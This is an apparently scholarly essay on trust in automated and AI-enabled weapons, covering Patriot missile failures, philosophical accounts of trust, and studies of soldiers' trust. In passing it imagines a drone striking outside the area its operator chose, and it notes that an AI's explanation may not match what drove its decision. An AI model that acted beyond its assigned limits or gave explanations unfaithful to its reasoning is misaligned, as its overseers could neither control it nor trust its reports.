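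Their data come from an experiment in which sixteen people searched aerial images with an automated arrow that was right 70 per cent of the time. Participants could instead choose an arrow that was always right but took five seconds to appear. Before each choice they saw the age of the automated system's data, the number of its sensors, or both. The automated arrow was unreliable if the data were more than 24 hours old or came from a single sensor.

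Participants generally chose the more suitable arrow. After picking the automated one, they seemed much worse at knowing when to ignore it, because only about a quarter of the arrows they ignored were wrong. Part of the reason is that they had already used the cues to avoid many of the bad arrows, which left fewer to reject. But on average they also overestimated the automated arrow's reliability, even after watching it fail repeatedly.

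### How the Patriot earned its reputation in 1991

The Patriot is the best-documented case of reliance that did not follow performance. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with the system as a psychologist, much of it for the Army. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic logic from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where the radar picture is more cluttered and misidentification is more likely. When it entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance to crews was therefore not to use automatic mode.

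In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles flew too fast for people to manage each engagement, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. The Army's project manager later calculated that the Patriot had succeeded against about 70 per cent of the Scuds that threatened protected areas.

Davis (1992), testifying to Congress for the General Accounting Office (GAO), said in *Operation Desert Storm* that the Army's records did not support this figure. One source was a spreadsheet based on telephone calls, and in several cases operators had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched. In another, a warhead counted as destroyed by a Patriot unless someone found damage on the ground, although some units had not looked. The assessment also did not mention how often crews had fired at false targets.

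GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of Patriot engagements. The true success rate may have been much higher, but the Army had not collected the data needed to tell. American commanders had declined to attach portable data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

In one undisputed failure, on 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not engage a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the computer handled time. To predict where a missile would appear next, the software used the missile's speed and the time on the system's internal clock. A small error in converting that time grew for as long as the system ran. After eight hours, it shifted the radar's search area by 55 metres.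 Israeli forces had recorded this drift, and their data reached the US Army two weeks before the attack. Extrapolating from the data shows that after about 20 hours the radar would look in the wrong place altogether, but the Army did not work this out at the time. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and its search area was off by 687 metres.

Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. Four days before the attack, the project office had warned users about "very long run times", but it didn't say how long was too long. The crew needed what Lee and See call temporal specificity, but they couldn't have gained it by paying closer attention, because they didn't know that the system's performance depended on how long it had been running.

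The Army was nevertheless very pleased with the Patriot after the war. According to Hawley, self-congratulation led to complacency, and then to unwarranted trust in automatic mode. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about this, but his arguments to the people who developed the system and its training "got nowhere". The Army went on to use less experienced crews and give them less training.

### The shootdowns of 2003

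In the invasion of Iraq, the Patriot's main job was again to stop ballistic missiles, and it did this well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of missiles that threatened defended areas and judged eight to be successes and the ninth a probable success. This is slightly more cautious than Razin and Alexander's report of nine interceptions.

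The coalition also flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties. Hawley counts eleven engagements in all, so nearly one in five hit an ally. That share is much more relevant than the rate per sortie to a crew deciding whether to fire. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a very low rate of misidentification can make friendly aircraft a large share of the apparent threats.

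The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how the system classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery. Programmers had based the classification rules on the many such missiles available worldwide rather than on the threat from Iraq, and the descending Tornado fit them. Its transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, did not respond, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

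The Patriot crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but their training had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. It also listed problems that the crew could not have solved in a minute. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Razin and Alexander's judgement that operators had the time and means to recognise the mistake is therefore rather harsh here. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation blamed the transponder and found no negligence by the crew, who had followed their procedures.

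On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last e-mail home, had named avoiding Patriots as one of his main concerns. According to the official summary in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for a missile and told its command centre, which made the same error, and then a second battery did too. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Such agreement is weak evidence when the batteries use the same equipment and can make the same mistake for the same reason.

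Hawley's account differs on whether anyone meant to fire. After the loss of the Tornado, units had put their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor found the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, the officer's mistake was a failure of functional specificity, because he did not know, or forgot, what the system would do in that mode.

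### What testing had and had not shown

Testers tried a few hundred aircraft flight paths before the war, so they would probably have missed a fault that appears once in 20,000 sorties, even if the simulated paths were realistic.

But tests and exercises had given some warning. The Defense Science Board wrote that the encrypted identification system had performed badly in many training exercises, and that it was puzzled why nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Hawley adds that operational tests between the wars had produced some of the same kinds of incident. Missing evidence was part of the problem, but the Army also trained crews to trust the system's identifications despite having evidence that should have lowered that trust.

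After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, went to the other extreme and withdrew the crews' authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for asking permission to be practical. Luckily, no more missiles came. The restriction protected aircraft, but it had as little resolution as the trust it replaced, because it applied regardless of how many missiles or friendly aircraft were in the sky.

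The decision rule supports something in between, with the choice of mode depending on the threat. In a mass missile attack, operators cannot keep up and each missed missile may kill many people, so automatic mode may well be the better choice. When there are thousands of friendly flights and only an occasional missile, crews have more reason to question each track. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control for much the same reason, but accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system.

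More human control helps only if people can use it. Hawley writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. The Army later taught Patriot crews to question the system's classifications, but did not lengthen training substantially, and he reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. The problem extends beyond the Patriot. In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the investigation blamed rushed training and failed equipment.

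### Is reliability the wrong basis for trust?

All this assumes that people can find out how often a system is right. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) argues that for some military AI they cannot. He accepts reliability as a standard for models that identify enemy vehicles, because people can in principle check the answers and retrain the model, but not for systems that predict an enemy's intentions or propose a plan. Nobody can check such an output when the commander has to act on it. The result may not show whether it was right either, because a plan that fails may still have been the best available, and one that succeeds may have rested on a spurious correlation.

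Pfaff would judge instead whether people and machines together fit their environment. They should detect and present the relevant information, produce plausible explanations, and revise those explanations as events unfold. He compares this to a predator, which needs to catch only enough prey to survive.

A defender of calibration can reply that forecasts have track records too. A single prediction that the enemy will attack at dawn is little evidence of how good the system is. But if a well-calibrated system has made several hundred predictions and given each a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them should have come true. Plans are harder to score, but the decision rule depends only on whether following the system's plans leads to smaller losses than following the staff's. Exercises and war games can provide some evidence on that. Pfaff's own standard, whether a system is good enough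 for a particular mission, place and time, is close to the standard for calibrated trust. It also depends on evidence of performance, just as judging whether a predator catches enough prey depends on its success rate.

The reply works less well when events are rare or when acting on a forecast changes the outcome. If a commander avoids a road because the system predicts an ambush, nobody may learn whether the enemy was waiting. An enemy who discovers how the system makes its predictions can also change his behaviour, and the system's good record is then weak evidence that its next prediction will be right.

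Pfaff's other objection is that people cannot always control these systems. Some are too fast and complex to supervise effectively, and people who merely watch them lose attention and skill. Drawing on a book by John Zerilli and colleagues, he argues that AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because frequent failures keep people alert. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) describes a related pattern among drivers, who went faster and followed other cars more closely when they had anti-lock brakes.

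A more reliable system can be safer even when its operators are less attentive. Suppose operators catch 60 per cent of the mistakes made by a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent of those made by a system that is right 99 per cent of the time. If they accept all the correct advice, 4 per cent of the final decisions are wrong with the first system and 0.9 per cent with the second.

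Suppose both systems then move to a town where each is right only 60 per cent of the time, and the operators keep their habits. The alert operators let through mistakes in 16 per cent of cases, and the inattentive ones in 36 per cent. High reliability becomes dangerous when conditions change and people go on relying on the system as before. Trust with good resolution and specificity is meant to prevent this, so the paradox is partly an argument for better calibration.

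An operator who has no time to intervene can't decide during an engagement whether to rely on the weapon. The commander has to make that decision earlier, when choosing whether to activate the weapon and under what conditions. The relevant performance is that of the weapon and its crew together, including how often the crew actually stops a mistaken engagement. If the crew almost never does, the commander should judge the weapon as if nobody were supervising it.

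## How does trust in a weapon's values differ from trust between people?

Calibration concerns how far to rely on a weapon. Regan and Davidovic's other condition is confidence in the weapon's values. They follow Roff and Danks in taking trust between people as the standard case, and they admit that such trust is much harder to develop in a machine. It may even be impossible, depending on what people do when they trust one another and how much of that a commander or operator needs from a weapon.

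### How soldiers learn what a comrade will do

Imagine a sergeant who has served with a private for a year. On an exercise, the private admitted to misreading a map when he could have blamed the radio. On patrol, when a motorcycle sped towards the squad, he was plainly frightened but shouted a second warning before raising his rifle. One night in a ruined school, something moves behind a curtain. Nobody has rehearsed this, but the sergeant sends him in first because she expects him to look before he shoots.

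The sergeant infers what the private cares about from what he has done, then uses that to predict what he will do in the school. Davidovic and Regan, quoting Roff and Danks, attribute this understanding to repeated interactions in which people judge how much of another's mindset to take on and how vulnerable to make themselves. The sergeant probably let the private carry the radio long before she let him go first through a door.

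Two incidents are a tiny sample, but they tell her a lot because she already knows much about people, including what fear does to them and why they lie about small mistakes. She can also ask him what he was thinking. She may still be wrong, since some people hide their motives well and others change under fire.

Soldiers also trust people they know nothing about. A wounded soldier trusts whichever medic reaches him. The moral philosopher Annette Baier gives a more extreme example in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), where people who lay down their arms and put out a white flag trust their enemies not to fire. This trust rests on roles, training and shared rules, with little or no knowledge of anyone's character. A fair comparison with trust in a weapon should therefore include the unknown medic as well as the familiar private.

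### Where a weapon differs from a comrade

Testers can collect far more evidence about a weapon than anyone has about a comrade. They can show the imagined drone a thousand vehicles, replay the ones it got wrong, and expect another copy of the same software to treat the same image the same way. But each observation supports fewer conclusions, because testers lack the general understanding of learned models that the sergeant has of people. A thousand results from daylight flights are therefore weak evidence of how the drone will perform at dusk. An update can also change the drone overnight, while a comrade's character usually changes slowly enough for others to notice.

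Motives are harder to compare. It is simpler to suppose that an object recogniser has no values than that it has hidden ones. Davidovic and Regan write that a machine's values may be inscrutable to the people who work with it, which suggests that the machine does have values. People chose the recogniser's training labels and confidence threshold, and anyone with access can look up both. It is much harder to find out which features of the images the model depends on.

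A comrade usually shares the danger. If a private's carelessness could get him killed too, his sergeant has a reason to rely on him even if she doubts his kindness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes Russell Hardin's theory that trustworthy people take our interests into account out of self-interest, because they want to keep their relationship with us. A drone has nothing to lose, so it lacks this motive to be trustworthy. That can be an advantage, because a frightened soldier may fire at a car that a machine would leave alone.

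An operator who trusts a weapon may not share the danger if the weapon errs. Baier treats trust as a relation with three parts, in which one person trusts another with something valuable. When an operator sends a drone to search a village, the valuable things include the lives of the villagers, who suffer if the trust is misplaced, though they never agreed to it. A soldier who trusts the wrong comrade is often harmed by the mistake himself and learns to be careful, but a drone operator many kilometres away may not even find out about a mistake.

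A soldier who wrongfully shoots someone can explain himself, apologise or face a court martial, and knowing this beforehand may restrain him. If an armed drone does the same, engineers can study its logs and the army can ground it, but the drone cannot answer for what happened, and the threat of blame affects only the people who build and use it.

### Trust and reliance since Baier

The difference philosophers have emphasized most is that people can betray those who trust them. Baier gave an example in 1986 of people relying on others without trusting them. Someone has poisoned the food in a shop, and customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there after they have stopped trusting the people around them, because they rely on newly hired guards to frighten off the poisoner.

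Baier first defines trust as reliance on another person's good will. People who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Mere reliance can rest on the other person's habits, fear or greed. Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

Trusting someone also means giving them some discretion, within limits. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. Even if he means well, he has acted in an untrustworthy way, because nobody entrusted him with the decoration. This part of her account applies to weapons more easily than the part about good will. A drone that strikes an enemy tank outside the area its operator chose has also done something nobody entrusted to it, even if the strike was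 lawful.

Later philosophers surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia doubted that trust is reliance on another person's good will. We trust strangers without assuming that they wish us well, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting him. Richard Holton thought that trust depends on the attitude of the person who trusts, who treats others as responsible for their actions and is ready to feel betrayed by them. Margaret Urban Walker distinguished predictive expectations, about what people will do, from normative expectations, about what they should do. She thought that trustworthy people could act from many motives, including pride in their role and fear of penalties.

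Katherine Hawley (not the Patriot psychologist) argued that people are trustworthy in some respect if they act in accordance with their commitments, "regardless of motive". This suits military life quite well, because the wounded can still trust a medic to treat them even if the medic does so mainly out of fear of the sergeant.

*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that many of Baier's successors overlooked her words "or at least let down". A defender who leaves the near post uncovered lets the goalkeeper down without betraying him. Betrayal involves disloyalty, as when an author promises a paper to one journal and sends it to a rival. The paper proposes that trusting people means making ourselves reliant on them within a joint enterprise.

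If that is right, a machine's inability to betray anyone separates trust in weapons from trust between soldiers less than it may seem, because much of the trust between soldiers does not involve betrayal either. It matters more whether the weapon takes part in the soldiers' shared work or is a tool they use for it. An object recogniser has not agreed to do a share of that work, although armed forces often speak of human-machine teams.

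### Is trusting a machine a category mistake?

*Caveat usor* (2023) describes two views of trust in AI. "Trust enthusiasts" want developers to produce trustworthy AI and think that people can and should then trust it. Many philosophers reply that trust exists only between people, and that trusting anything else is a category mistake.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) makes the philosophers' case in detail, against guidelines from a European Commission expert group. Ryan breaks trust into five parts: confidence that someone will do something, belief in their competence, vulnerability to them, the possibility of betrayal, and a belief about their motive. AI can satisfy the first three. But Ryan argues that AI can't betray us, because only a full moral agent can, and that it can't be motivated by good will, which requires feelings, or by obligation, which requires responsibility. That leaves a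 prediction based on past performance, which some theorists call rational trust and Ryan calls reliance.

He borrows an example from Nancy Potter, about a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears the consequences of treating them badly. They can rely on him, but he isn't trustworthy. A military counterpart would be a guard who treats prisoners decently while an inspector is in the camp. The guard's record is spotless, but his motive matters in practice because it determines when his good conduct will end, which will probably be when the inspection does.

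Al, in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, mentions two arguments in defense of trust in AI: some people experience it, and we trust other non-human things such as animals and institutions. The experience proves little, because a critic can call it a mistake. Institutions differ from AI because they consist of people who can make promises. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a form of trust that extends to objects, as when a climber trusts a rope by putting its reliability out of mind. This convincingly describes how people treat equipment, but it also fits the Patriot crews who stopped questioning what their screens showed, so Regan and Davidovic need a more discriminating notion of trust.

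*Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023) offers a better starting point. It argues that an AI system is trustworthy if it meets the obligations that come from its function. A smoke alarm, for example, has no intentions, but it ought to sound when there is smoke. A function can be bad, however, as an anti-personnel mine's is, so people have to make sparing protected persons part of a weapon's function.

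The strongest reply combines this idea with Hawley's and Walker's. If trust between people does not require a particular motive, a weapon's lack of motives does not disqualify it from being trusted. A weapon cannot make commitments, but the state that fields it has commitments under the law of war, and the weapon's behaviour can keep or break them. An operator can therefore expect the weapon to spare an ambulance in the normative sense, as something that ought to happen, and hold people responsible if it does not. Kant's neighbours expected him at a certain hour only in the predictive sense, because they did not think he owed it to them.

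Ryan could accept all of this and answer that the operator trusts the state and only relies on the weapon. He may well be right that "trust" is the wrong word for the operator's attitude to the weapon. But Regan and Davidovic could replace "trust" with "justified confidence" throughout without changing what they ask testers to do, so his objection doesn't undermine their second condition.

Using the word "trust" for AI may still affect how people behave. Ryan worries that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. Schneier, in *AI and Trust*, expects people to think of AIs as friends when they are services. Razin and Alexander report that a human-like face, voice or way of speaking leads people to expect more human-like behaviour in general. An operator whose decision-support software gives explanations in considerate English might assume it has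 scruples that nobody has tested.

In a post titled *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Al himself rejects trust in AI for a different reason, arguing that trust has a function that is missing from our dealings with machines. Ferrario found it "somewhat disheartening" that scholars were still debating reliance and trust in AI at the end of 2025.

### Conduct that conforms to values the weapon does not hold

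In their October 2023 report, Regan and Davidovic write that the more advanced a weapon is, the more people need "the kind of values-based trust that we have in other human beings". Ryan's objection applies in full to this claim. In a journal article published earlier that year, they ask only for confidence that a system will operate "in conformity with appropriate ethical values". This weaker requirement is much easier to defend, because a system can conform to a value without holding it, just as a locked door conforms to its owner's wish for privacy without valuing privacy.

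The weaker version has a different problem. Regan and Davidovic describe the goal as "predictable performance in accord with" principles such as the rules of war. A critic could say this goal is just predictability described in ethical terms, so their two conditions are really one.

The objection can be put more exactly. Let P(a | c) be the probability that the drone takes action a in context c. Someone who knows these probabilities for every relevant context has everything that predictability-based trust requires. Now let V be the set of actions that violate ethical standards in that context. The probability of a violation is

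P(violation | c) = Σ P(a | c), summed over every action a in V

Anyone who knows the probabilities and what V contains can calculate this sum, so confidence that the drone will conform to ethical values adds no new fact about the drone.

The two conditions still differ. The second requires the sum to be small, which rules out the mine. Someone also has to decide what belongs in V, and no amount of data about the drone can settle that. Whether a strike is wrong may depend on things the camera cannot capture, such as how many civilians are sheltering in the cellar.

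Written rules may not settle what belongs in V either. The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts Andrew Kirton's example of a navy veteran whose ship had sunk. The rescuers followed their duty to save the officers first, although the officers were relatively safe on lifeboats while the enlisted men struggled in the water. The veteran felt betrayed because he had trusted the rescuers to ignore that duty. A weapon could fail people in the same way by following its rules exactly, and testers who took V from the rulebook would record no violation.

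The critic's argument also assumes that we know the probabilities for every context, but we know them only roughly, and only for the conditions that testers tried. Suppose two versions of the imagined drone each encountered 50 armoured ambulances in testing and marked none as targets. One version's model depends on the red cross emblem, and the other's on the pale paint that all 50 happened to have. In winter the enemy repaints its ambulances in grey and white camouflage but leaves the emblem visible. The first version still does not mark them, but the second begins to. Their test records were identical, so a commander could have foreseen the difference only by knowing what each model depended on.

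That knowledge helps us predict the weapon's behavior in some of the ways that knowing the camp guard's motive helped us predict the guard's. How far good conduct extends depends on what produces it, whether a motive or a patch of paint. Values-based trust remains distinct even if we don't require the weapon to hold values, because it includes a claim about why the weapon behaves acceptably, and that claim has implications for untested cases.

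A critic could fairly call this a deeper kind of predictability, but the same could be said of trust between people. Some theorists hold that trusting a person means judging that the risk of relying on them is low, which the Stanford Encyclopedia, following Karen Jones, calls a "risk-assessment" view. The sergeant's knowledge of the private's values is also a good way to predict what the private will do.

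Even the better drone generalises much less than a soldier who understands that ambulances are protected because the wounded are out of the fight. Suppose an enemy troop carrier with no emblem stops in a field, and men start carrying the wounded up its ramp on stretchers. The soldier would see that the same reason may apply here, and would at least hesitate. Both versions of the drone would mark the carrier as a target, because they respond to the emblem and have no access to the reason for it.

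A more capable system might hold back when it detects the stretchers and give the right reason, but its behaviour might not depend on that reason. RUSI warns that an AI system's explanation is a story about a decision and should not be mistaken for the decision itself. People also give reasons that did not motivate them, but the sergeant can check the private's words against a year of his conduct.

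### Trusting the people behind the weapon

The designers, testers, lawyers and commanders behind a weapon have motives, can answer for their actions and can betray people. For example, an engineer who hides a failed test betrays the crew who will use the weapon. One might therefore say that the operator relies on the weapon but trusts the people behind it.

Ryan defends this view with the example of eBay, whose users rely on the website and its algorithms to work but trust the company, or the people in it, to protect them from fraud. RUSI similarly expects that, as AI applications mature, trust will usually extend to the provider as well as the system. Razin and Alexander say that trust draws on the user's confidence that he and the system share an understanding of the mission and its goals. They add that, with a machine, that understanding belongs to its creator as much as to the system.

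Razin and Alexander also quote Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2021 that operators must come to trust the outputs of AI systems, commanders the "legal, ethical, and moral foundations" of the AI, and the American people the values that the department has built into every application. Most citizens will never see a weapon's test results, so they have little choice but to trust the institution. *Trusting technology to wage war* points out that allies also need confidence in each other's systems.

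This view explains why an operator can reasonably use a weapon he doesn't understand, just as a patient can take a drug without knowing chemistry. It also keeps responsibility with people. But trust in people cannot replace evidence about the weapon. The engineers behind the paint-dependent drone may have cared a great deal about ambulances. Their values influenced what they tried to build, but they were wrong about what the model had learned.

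The operator has also had none of the repeated dealings with these people that made the private predictable, and he has probably never met a tester. He has to go by the institution's record and incentives. Razin and Alexander observe that vendors generally want to maximise trust, whereas testers should want it to fit the evidence. Official assurances can be wrong even when no one sets out to deceive, as the Army's inflated figures for the Patriot were in 1991. Honest testers may also be too few to do the work properly, which is a concern after the recent cuts at the Pentagon.

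Institutions also have to satisfy people who want different things. Karen Jones noted that when two people count on us for incompatible things, we can be trustworthy to one only by being untrustworthy to the other. A weapons programme faces this conflict when generals count on it to deliver by spring and crews count on it to hold the weapon back until testing is finished.

One remedy is to let people check the test results themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the more we monitor and constrain someone, the less we are trusting them, at least beyond a certain point. That can be a loss between friends, but it helps an operator, because someone who can read the ambulance results has less to take on trust from the testers and better grounds for the trust that remains.

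RUSI considers trust in the organisation the hardest kind to achieve and arguably the most critical. It focuses mainly on how headquarters, careers and decision-making must change for commanders to use AI well. Those changes could help an operator question a weapon's output, but they would not show whether the output was lawful.

### Performance, structural and affective trust

Razin and Alexander distinguish three types of trust that help show where these positions disagree. Performance trust is the expectation of competence, structural trust is the expectation of integrity, and affective trust is the expectation of benevolence.

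| Type of trust | What a comrade can offer | What a weapon can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Skill and training | Measured performance in tested conditions |
| Structural | Values, discipline and fear of punishment | Conduct that conforms to law and ethics, as far as what it depends on allows |
| Affective | Loyalty and good will | At most, behaviour that serves the user's goal |

Trust based on predictability is trust in a system's performance. RUSI's account also starts with this kind of trust, because it does not require the system to have intentions or morality. Whether the system is used ethically therefore depends mostly on the purpose people use it for and on the organisation around it.

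Regan and Davidovic add structural trust in the weapon itself. A weapon can meet Razin and Alexander's definition of structural trust because it doesn't require the trustee to follow the rules for the right reasons. Structural trust also covers Simion and Kelp's obligations, Walker's normative expectations and Hawley's commitments. Ryan would say that only people can be trusted in this way, while Roff and Danks wanted something closer to knowledge of the weapon's own values and motives.

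The good will Baier describes belongs with affective trust. A weapon's lack of it matters less than we might expect, because such good will is directed at the person who trusts, or at what that person cares about, whereas the rules of war mostly protect other people: prisoners, enemy wounded and civilians on either side. Loyalty to comrades can even work against those rules, as when a soldier lies to protect a friend who has shot a prisoner. A soldier may trust someone with his life but not trust him to guard prisoners, so a survey that asks soldiers to compare a weapon with a comrade needs to make clear which kind of trust it means.

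## What have studies of soldiers' trust found?

Researchers have studied soldiers' trust in machines by asking soldiers about it, recording what they do and measuring physical reactions such as heart rate. These measures don't always agree, even for the same person. Most of the machines were prototypes, simulated aids or weapons described only in written scenarios, and few of the soldiers had used them for long. The findings are therefore mostly about early impressions.

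### Questionnaires, behaviour and physiological signals

A questionnaire asks people directly about their attitude. Porter and Fealing (2022) argue in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* that measuring trust accurately requires a validated scale, a set of questions that researchers have checked against other evidence. Behaviour alone can be misleading about trust, because people also rely on machines out of boredom or because a task is too much for one person. A questionnaire can also cover situations too dangerous to stage. But the answers depend on what each respondent takes "trust" to mean, and soldiers usually give them before or after a mission, when they have nothing to lose by being wrong.

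Behavioural measures record reliance directly. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) lists five that suit military flying: handing the automation a task, following its recommendations, leaving it alone even when it errs, overriding it, and the time taken to respond to its alerts. An earlier review from the same Army laboratory rated measures of this kind above questionnaires and physiological signals. A computer can log them throughout a mission, but the log doesn't show why the operator acted. For example, an operator may switch off a drone because they doubt it or because they want to save its battery.

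Physiological measures such as heart rate, skin response and eye movements could track trust continuously without interrupting anyone. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, described a test system for dogfights in which software flies the aircraft while the pilot does other work and can take over at any time. Taylor planned to estimate the pilot's trust from such signals, together with takeovers and attention to other tasks. Ranes and colleagues left such measures out of their own study because the suitable ones all track arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust. A pilot's raised pulse may reflect doubt about the software or the stress of being under fire.

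An experiment funded by the simulator company CAE USA shows how weak a signal of trust heart rate can be. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience in an F-16 simulator, where they directed four robotic aircraft against enemy air defences. Each wore a wrist sensor, but the simulator's metal shell blocked much of the data and the experimenters made mistakes, so only the pilots' heart rates were usable. Scielzo and Lin compared the pilots' heart rates within 30 seconds of feedback on whether a target had been real with their heart rates at other times. The difference was statistically significant but only about 7 per cent of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much readings vary. Testing heart rate as a signal of trust would also require comparing moments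 of high trust with moments of low trust, which this analysis did not do.

### The Trust of Automated Systems Test

Many early questionnaires drew on ideas about trust between people. According to a lecture abstract in the *Proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society 2019 Annual Meeting*, they tended to treat machines as human and attribute intentions to fairly simple decision procedures. Operators disliked this, and data quality suffered.

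Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, where Tate works, designed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) to avoid the problem. People rate its nine statements from 1 to 7. Four are about whether the user understands what the system should do, what it can do, its limits and how it carries out tasks. The other five are about performance, including whether the system helps the user achieve goals, performs consistently, performs "the way it should", rarely surprises the user and provides information the user feels comfortable relying on.

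Wojton, Porter and colleagues validated TOAST in 2020 with one military-affiliated sample and one civilian sample. In both samples, the answers fell into the two intended groups, and the scores predicted people's scores on related psychological measures. This is good evidence that TOAST is coherent and agrees with other measures of similar attitudes, but not that people with high scores will rely more on a real system.

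Porter and Fealing looked for that evidence with 294 people recruited online. Participants sorted boxes of full cartridges, which soldiers needed, from boxes of empty casings, which had to go to a warehouse for refilling. They could leave the choice to an automated helper, which was right 90 per cent of the time for half of them and 60 per cent for the others. They filled in TOAST before they started, after a round in which they decided box by box, and at the end. During the first round, scores fell among people with the less accurate helper and held steady among those with the more accurate one, so their stated trust responded to performance.

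In the second round, participants had to choose a sorting method for four boxes at a time, and each block of four had a different penalty for mistakes, from 1 point to 100. The share who chose to sort by hand rose from 56 per cent at the lowest penalty to 66–69 per cent at the highest penalties. Final TOAST scores were almost uncorrelated with this choice (r = −0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

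Porter and Fealing correlated TOAST scores with an unusual measure of behaviour, the slope of each person's response to rising penalties. Someone who always used the helper and someone who never used it would both have a slope of zero. The result therefore shows that TOAST did not predict how people react to rising penalties, but it does not show whether the scale can predict how much they rely on a system overall.

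### What aviators said and what they did

Ranes and colleagues tested the link more directly, with 17 active-duty Army aviators who had flown about 2,200 hours on average. In four sessions of about five minutes each, the aviators did four jobs at once on a computer: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any job to automation whenever they liked, and were prompted to do so when their performance slipped. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two sessions and 90 per cent in the other two.

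Before the sessions, the aviators answered six questions about how much they generally trusted automation. After each session, they filled in a widely used twelve-item checklist of trust and distrust that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Aviators who generally trusted automation more gave higher trust ratings after the sessions. But neither questionnaire predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they switched it on themselves or whether they followed the prompts.

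The type of job was a much better predictor of whether the aviators would delegate it. Out of 68 sessions, they chose to delegate resource management in 59 and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. Using the automation raised their scores by about one point for every 10 per cent more time it was switched on, but did not make the work feel easier.

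Ranes and colleagues call this a gap between belief and behaviour. The sample of 17 people is too small to show that the two are unrelated. A simple correlation between general trust and use would have to reach almost 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. The study does show that a commander should not use an aviator's questionnaire to predict how that aviator will behave when busy.

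The aviators used the automation about equally at 70 and at 90 per cent reliability. In Lee and See's terms this looks like poor resolution, but it may have been sensible. A person doing four jobs at once should hand one over if the automation does it better than he can with a quarter of his attention, and 70 per cent reliability may have been good enough. To know whether it was, we would need to see how well the aviators did the job manually under the same load.

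### The Army's "battle buddy" questionnaire

None of these participants was using a weapon. In 2023 the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, and an Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey took on measuring soldiers' trust in armed autonomous systems. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe collecting data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events. The main weapons were a drone that drops munitions and a four-legged robot with a gun.

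| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with the robots expected by 2030 and by 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four types of drone, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and quadruped |
| Force-on-force exercises | 18 | Fought mock battles by day and night over three weeks, eleven of them in a platoon with the armed drone |
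| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used the quadruped and AI mission-planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from the drone (18 soldiers) or trained with the armed quadruped (6) |

Two strengths of the sequence were that the soldiers had relevant training and that many answered the questions several times. The platoon with the drone, for example, answered them before and after training, after the platoon missions and after the company missions. Researchers also followed units for a month with body cameras and audio recorders to learn how soldiers show trust in their behaviour.

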